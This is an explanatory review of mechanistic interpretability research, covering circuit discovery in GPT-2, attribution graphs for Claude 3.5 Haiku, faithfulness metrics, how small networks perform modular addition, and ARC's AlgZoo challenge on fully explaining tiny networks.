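Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. To test minimality, they checked each head in the circuit and found that it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting.

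The completeness test was harder. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some that made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole logit difference. Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, which came even closer to the full model, within 0.1, but did worse on the easier completeness tests.

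If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters. But when both names are repeated, the three-step procedure discards them and gives no answer, whereas the model still preferred "Mary" about 77% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens on these passages. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

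### How to build an attribution graph

MLPs are hard to include in a circuit because a feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders. Because a transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, its sparse features can stand in for the layer's computation.

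Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this into a method for mapping a model's computation on one prompt. Their transcoder has features at every layer. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Each feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later layers, so the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is a sum over that layer and the earlier ones:

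ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Training makes these predictions close to the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the approximation by adding an error node at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

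Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If a source feature s has activation a_s and its connection to a target feature t has strength w_st, then its contribution to t is

A_st = a_s w_st

An activation of 2 multiplied by a strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. If the only other contribution is −0.1, the target receives 0.5 and becomes active when its threshold is below that. The strength w_st corresponds to k in the leap-year network, but it includes the frozen attention weights, so it generally changes from prompt to prompt.

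The attribution graph maps all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and connections that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

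Researchers then group the features by hand. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough. Finally, researchers strengthen or weaken a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

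### A planned rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to do something like choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

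The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features there for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of that line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in the graph for "like", where they contributed to features that are active before phrases such as "like a". This helped set up a comparison that could end in "rabbit".

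When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" features from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". This worked at the line break but not at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. One of the altered lines ended in "hare" instead, so the features may represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

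These experiments are strong evidence that, in some poems, information about the last word of a line is present before the line starts and affects the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues reasonably call this planning, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the other planned words, or the model does not always plan. The graph does not show which explanation is correct, so it is not enough to predict whether the model will plan its next couplet. It also does not show how the model chooses between "rabbit" and "habit".

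### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are from the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without its corrections, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller 18-layer model, for which their largest transcoder had 10 million features. The two models had the same most likely next token for 50% of the prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. The error nodes guarantee that the corrected version matches the original on its own prompt, so that match is not evidence for the graph.

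Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past one. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest came from error nodes. The share from error nodes can be much larger on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see features for refusing the request but could not trace what had activated them. This is a problem for safety work, which often focuses on such prompts.

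Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the later one, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B. It omits the main step, which is how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

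The interventions confirm the graphs only roughly. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a fairly good rank correlation, 0.72, with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects.

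An exact account of the mechanism would predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer. The tests in the case studies were easier to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer range that gave the largest effect.

### Tracing attention and using neurons

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing account of attention. If researchers write the residual stream at the query position and at the key position as sums of features, with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ at the query and bⱼ and uⱼ at the key, then, leaving out bias and error terms, a head's attention score is

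score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that did most to raise or lower the score.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the list included features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. Removing these features from the key side stopped the model from copying "Sally", and it predicted generic aunts' names instead. For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues then tried to trace how the model had computed the "correct answer" features, but error nodes prevented this.

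Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, another when they did not, and the answer depended on which set was active. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence for the plausible guess that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question.

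Some of the attention problem remains. A head divides its attention among all the positions, so a full explanation has to cover why the other positions scored lower, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. The method also replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. It has not become standard either. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, still freezes attention and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

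Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, avoided error nodes by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. Neurons had looked like a poor basis for circuits partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using individual neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect scores. Arora and colleagues still froze attention when calculating how much each neuron contributed, but tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

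Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known cases, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which helped produce "Austin", but there was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". In Llama, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in the earlier study. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. The two methods found similar steps in two different models, which is encouraging.

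A circuit includes connections as well as neurons. When Arora and colleagues also scored the connections in the verb-agreement circuit, they needed about 100,000 of them to pass 80% faithfulness. They accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated pipeline to help with interpretation.

Many questions about a model don't require tracing the whole circuit. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools, argue that existing methods are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions about models. This seems right for a question such as whether Claude used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin", which depends on a few links that researchers can test. Predicting the model's answers to new questions requires knowing more than a few links.

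### From one prompt to the next

An attribution graph describes one prompt and leaves out any feature that is inactive on that prompt. In the leap-year network, feature E is active on century years that are not leap years. A graph for 1996 would show the "divisible by 4" feature raising the score for "leap", and every connection in it could be correct. But E is inactive on 1996, so the graph would not show the exception that decides the answer for 1900.

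Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model makes up an answer, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, and inactive features do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works well when someone already suspects what is missing and knows which prompts to compare.

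Combining graphs from many prompts is difficult because similar prompts can use different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. A rule about when the model writes "during" would have to combine many such features.

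Another approach is to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked fairly well for two-digit addition, where the researchers could restrict the analysis to a few thousand relevant features. Elsewhere they found the weights hard to interpret. Many large weights connect features that are never active together on real text, so these weights do not affect what the model does. Filtering by how often features are active together removes many of these weights, but it also hides cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive. The weights also omit influences that pass through attention.

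Circuits for a whole task are broader, but they still depend on the chosen text. The GPT-2 circuit describes how the model handles sentences built from 15 templates, and its heads may do other things elsewhere. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they built a tool called HeadVis partly because earlier studies had shown that an attention head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. The label "name mover" therefore describes what a head does in the template sentences, and it may be a poor guide to what the same head does in computer code.

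### When other components take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they removed the ones they knew about. These heads had seemed mainly responsible for the answer, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to perform the same function.

When researchers remove some of a model's attention heads, other heads can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a set of heads contributes 3 to a logit difference of 4. If researchers remove those heads and others add 2.8 in response, the difference falls only to 3.8. The removed heads then appear to have contributed 0.2 instead of 3.

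A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still be only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit on its own would get a perfect faithfulness score. We would then expect from this explanation that damaging the circuit would make the model fail, but the model would keep working because the other circuit is intact.

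Only four of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues studied closely resembled name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. An algorithm-level description would have to specify what these heads normally do and what makes them change. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

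Kamath and colleagues saw signs of the same compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To change how the model completed the Aunt Sally prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed in the interventions they used to test their graphs, so they would not have detected this compensation.

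### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Even the 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can replace activations with zeros, an average, or values from another input. They can remove whole components or single connections, at every token or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. It then tested the GPT-2 circuit under several reasonable alternatives. Some scores were above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others were below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

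A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, a score of about 85%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they scored each prompt first.

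Scores also varied widely between prompts. They were consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a serious weakness because the explanation is meant to predict individual answers.

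The right ablation method depends on which task researchers want to explain, because each method tests a different one. In the GPT-2 study, every sentence calls for a name at the end. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences keeps the information that a name comes next and removes only the information about which name. Setting the output to zero removes both. Averaging therefore tests how the model chooses between Mary and John, while zeroing also tests how it predicts that a name comes next.

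Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection looks necessary can depend on how it is tested, even when the algorithm is known. They used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a written program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses its input only to learn the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Replacing that input with activations from another text preserves the position information, so the connection carrying it looks unnecessary, but setting the activations to zero destroys the information and makes the connection look essential.

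An earlier study tested three automated search methods against a circuit defined by zeroing activations, but the methods themselves swapped activations between inputs, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used swapping both to define the circuit and to search for it, removing single connections throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The methods were better than they had seemed, but the "correct" circuit depended on the choice between zeroing and swapping, which the program did not determine.

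*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for circuits, with fixed pairs of inputs for patching. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It also gives separate scores for how well circuits do the task and how closely they behave like the full model, which earlier scores had mixed together. Both scores are based on a circuit's faithfulness, f, scaled so that 0 means no better than a model with every component ablated and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. *MIB* measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The first score is the area under f across these sizes, which is larger when circuits do the task well. The second is the area between f and 1, which is smaller when circuits behave like the model.

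Leaving out the negative name movers can push f above 1, because they reduce the model's preference for the right name. If f were 1.2 at every size, the first measure would be 1.2, which is better than the score of 1 for circuits that matched the model exactly. The second would be 0.2, which is worse than the score of 0 for an exact match. Mueller and colleagues recommend the second measure for anyone who wants to explain the full algorithm, including the parts that make the model worse at the task.

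The benchmark lets researchers compare search methods. Mueller and colleagues got the best circuits from methods that estimate each component's contribution and from methods that learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

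A high score shows only that a circuit reproduces the model's preferences on the chosen pairs of inputs. Researchers don't know the true circuit in an ordinary model, so they can't compare the proposed circuit with it. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to implement a known circuit for identifying indirect objects, so that they could check directly whether each method had found the right connections.

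## Has the algorithm of any trained network been fully described?

Researchers have come closest to a full description with small networks they trained on simple tasks. For these tasks, researchers know the right answer for every input, and the networks are small enough for one person to examine every part.

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 at 113. The network they studied most closely has 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 parameters.

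They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had probably memorised the answers it was trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorisation can't explain it, so the network must have learned some general method.

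### Adding numbers by rotation

Suppose p numbers sit at equal distances around a circle, so that the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2π/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It looks up a vector for each number that contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines the two points by these identities:

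cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It gives each candidate answer c the score

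cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every sum, so the network can store them as weights. For 10 + 3, the score is 1 for c = 1, 0.87 for c = 2 and −1 for c = 7.

On a circle with 113 numbers, the score for a neighbouring answer would be 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network solves this by using five circles. On circle k the angle between consecutive numbers is k × 360°/113, and the network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on others. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number up scores about −2.

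### How well the description fits

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the circles in the vectors that the network looks up for each number. The vectors contain waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of those six.

They then found the identities in the MLP. For frequency 14, one combination of the neurons' outputs was about 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is close to 44 cos(w(a + b)). For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

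Replacing the outputs of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%.

The method also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training if it could use only the five frequencies. They found that the rotation method had been forming for thousands of passes before the network's answers to new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came as training removed what the network had memorised, but the researchers could not predict when this would happen.

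Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is fair for predicting the network's answers. But their description idealises the network. It lacks a good formula for 79 neurons, and the network does slightly better when the parts it omits are removed. They also found the neurons' formulas by fitting them to activations on the possible inputs, rather than deducing them from the weights. This matters little here because a computer can test every input pair in moments, but it would matter for a network with too many inputs to test.

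Finding the description also depends on looking at the network in the right way. Later work, such as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the approach to other mathematical groups, but networks that do modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), these networks looked messy only because researchers had kept the numbers in their usual order. With 7 as the modulus, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁶, which equals 1, the remainder when 2 × 4 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

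### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with 59 numbers and found that some used a different method. The rotation method, which they call the Clock, has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and attention makes this possible. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant and so could not help with multiplication. Both networks added perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but only the standard transformer behaved like a Clock.

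The other network used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint between 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, is (−0.68, −0.18), at 195°. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 are on that line too. The lines for different sums cut the circle like a pizza, and the network only has to find which line is closest to the midpoint.

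It can do this by doubling the angle, since 15° doubles to 30° and 195° doubles to 390°, which is the same direction. Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. A network can build an absolute value from two neurons, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza gives it 0.71 for 8 + 5 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. If the two numbers are opposite, as 1 and 7 are, the midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network gets these pairs right by using several circles.

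Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by restricting each network to one circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza predicts, while the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On each of the constant-attention network's main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Both unmodified networks answered every sum correctly, so their answers alone could not have distinguished the two methods.

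Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between constant and normal. Networks closer to constant attention tended to use the Pizza and those closer to normal attention tended to use the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, this change occurred closer to normal attention. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Many of the networks didn't clearly use circles. Of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly, only about 34% passed a strict test for circular arrangements. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later. So even for addition, a researcher can't assume that the description of one network applies to another.

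*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind these different networks, so the Clock and the Pizza might be two versions of the same method. But predicting how a damaged network will fail still requires knowing which version it uses.

### A stricter standard

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to researchers who want full descriptions. ARC thinks the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

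ARC also has an unusually exact idea of what an explanation should provide. It should give a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a quantity such as accuracy that is deduced from the network's weights rather than measured on sampled inputs. If a network has to choose between ten positions, a crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. To get a better estimate, someone would use the weights to work out why the network does better than chance.

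An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody there has a clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In the post's example, every number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampling estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate could instead assume that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated across numbers, so that the unchecked numbers average zero. The estimate would then be 40 divided by about a billion, or almost zero. If that assumption were wrong, someone would have to find the pattern that made it wrong and add it to the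 calculation.

This rule is useful for safety because a model could behave well on every sampled input and still fail badly on a rare one.

ARC judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. It compares their errors with those of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. It also uses surprise accounting, which adds how much of the network's performance remains unexplained to the assumptions and checks the explanation required, both measured in bits. A result with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of happening counts as n bits of surprise.

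For example, if a network gave the right answer for each of 199 years, and each answer had been a coin toss, its success would carry 199 bits of surprise. Suppose a researcher checks the signs of 20 weights, each equally likely to have been positive or negative, and can then prove that all 199 answers must be right. The explanation uses 20 bits and leaves no surprise in the answers, so the total is 20. If the network has memorised a table, the researcher may have to check all 199 entries, and the total stays at 199.

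ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible parameters. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be short. A network that memorised 199 separate answers could be fully understood with a 199-bit explanation, because training also had to get each answer right.

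### The network with 10 parameters

ARC has worked most on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, the network should choose the first position. It reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden neurons h:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

The neurons start at zero. After the network processes the last number, a third matrix turns the neurons' values into a logit for each position. ARC describes three of these networks in detail and measures their accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

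| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC used what it learned from this network to hand-build a similar one that is always right. In the handmade network, one neuron's final value is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other's is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 1.2 and 0.5, these values are 0 and 0.7. The output weights turn them into logits of −0.7 for the first position and 0.7 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second.

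The trained network is slightly less accurate. Its ReLUs divide the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the second logit minus the first is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between regions. The network is right if this is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four regions, ARC could prove that the sign is always right by checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, they would have to be equal for the network to be always right, and they actually differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network can therefore make mistakes there when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. The share of pairs close enough to cause a mistake is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

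This needed only a few calculations, whereas measuring such a low error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them. Comparing a₀ and a₁ in four regions adds 4 bits. The two remaining regions each match to within 1 part in 2,048, which counts as 11 bits, so together they add 22. The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing is left to explain. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as many bits to produce the network, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

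By this standard, at least one trained network has a full description. A person can check the description against the weights and use it to predict how often the network will fail and on which inputs.

But ARC did this largely by checking the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially as a recurrent network reads more numbers, so the same approach would soon need more bits than the weights contain. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between different parts of the calculation, and the resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than for the first. ARC also built a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

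### The network with 432 parameters

The third network reads ten numbers, which is too many for ARC to check every region. Its researchers looked for meaningful neurons instead and found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that keep track of the largest number so far. After slightly rounding the weights, the updates for these neurons are

n₂_new = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄_new = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Suppose that n₂ + n₄ equals the largest number so far, M, where M is zero if no number has been positive. Then n₂ becomes M, and n₄ becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is M plus that amount, which is the new largest number. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is right at the beginning and stays right after every step. With four example numbers, the values are:

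| New number | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Three more neurons use this pair. Neuron 7 is approximately ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x), the amount by which the new number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 is approximately ReLU(n₂ − x). Because n₂ is one step behind, neuron 6 compares the new number with the largest of the earlier numbers, excluding the one just before it. Neuron 1 similarly excludes the number two places back.

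To find the second-largest number, it helps to leave out each number in turn and take the maximum of the rest. In the table, the maximum is 1.5 if one leaves out 0.4, 0.7 or 1.1, but drops to 1.1, the second-largest number, if one leaves out 1.5. ARC built a network by hand that calculates these maximums for the ten numbers, with 99% accuracy.

The trained network can't be a copy of the handmade one, which has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. ARC has not found counterparts in it for most of the trained network's neurons. The five neurons it explained were fairly easy to isolate because they have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven have many more. (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to avoid this problem by training networks in which most weights are zero.)

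The formulas for the five neurons are also only approximate. Small errors in n₂ and n₄ carry over to the neurons that use them, and ARC says the errors become more significant for more complex neurons. ARC has not worked out how large they become or how often they change the answer. So the formulas explain some of what the network does, but not why its accuracy is 95.3% instead of 90% or 99%, or which sequences it gets wrong.

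### Attempts to meet the challenge

ARC asked other researchers for a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing. One run of the network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. Running it on a thousand random inputs would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and a laptop could do this in well under a second. To rule out lucky estimates, ARC suggests testing a method on many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

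Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained about 99% of the variation in the four neurons, but the reader had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce it. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons or worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

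Martin Keane went further and found that the hidden neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights turn the position along the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller adjustment then indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so an explanation probably has to account for most of them.

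When Keane set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its usual mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. A description of this simplified case may explain how the network finds the answer, but it leaves out the cause of the mistakes that a mechanistic estimate has to count.

One commenter asked Keane to use the explanation to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active after each of the two largest numbers arrives. Once these are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, though it differs for every pair of positions. Keane was unsure whether this was what ARC had asked for, and the thread contains no estimate of the accuracy.

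ARC has since worked mostly on other problems. *Competing with sampling* had already set out ARC's belief that mechanistic estimates can match sampling much more generally, and ARC has since beaten sampling on some networks with random weights. As of late September 2026, ARC had announced a contest to improve its methods for random networks, but had not announced a solution for the 432-parameter network.

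Trained networks are harder than random ones because training gives their weights structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem that involves finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. It also says that good small examples should help a great deal, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

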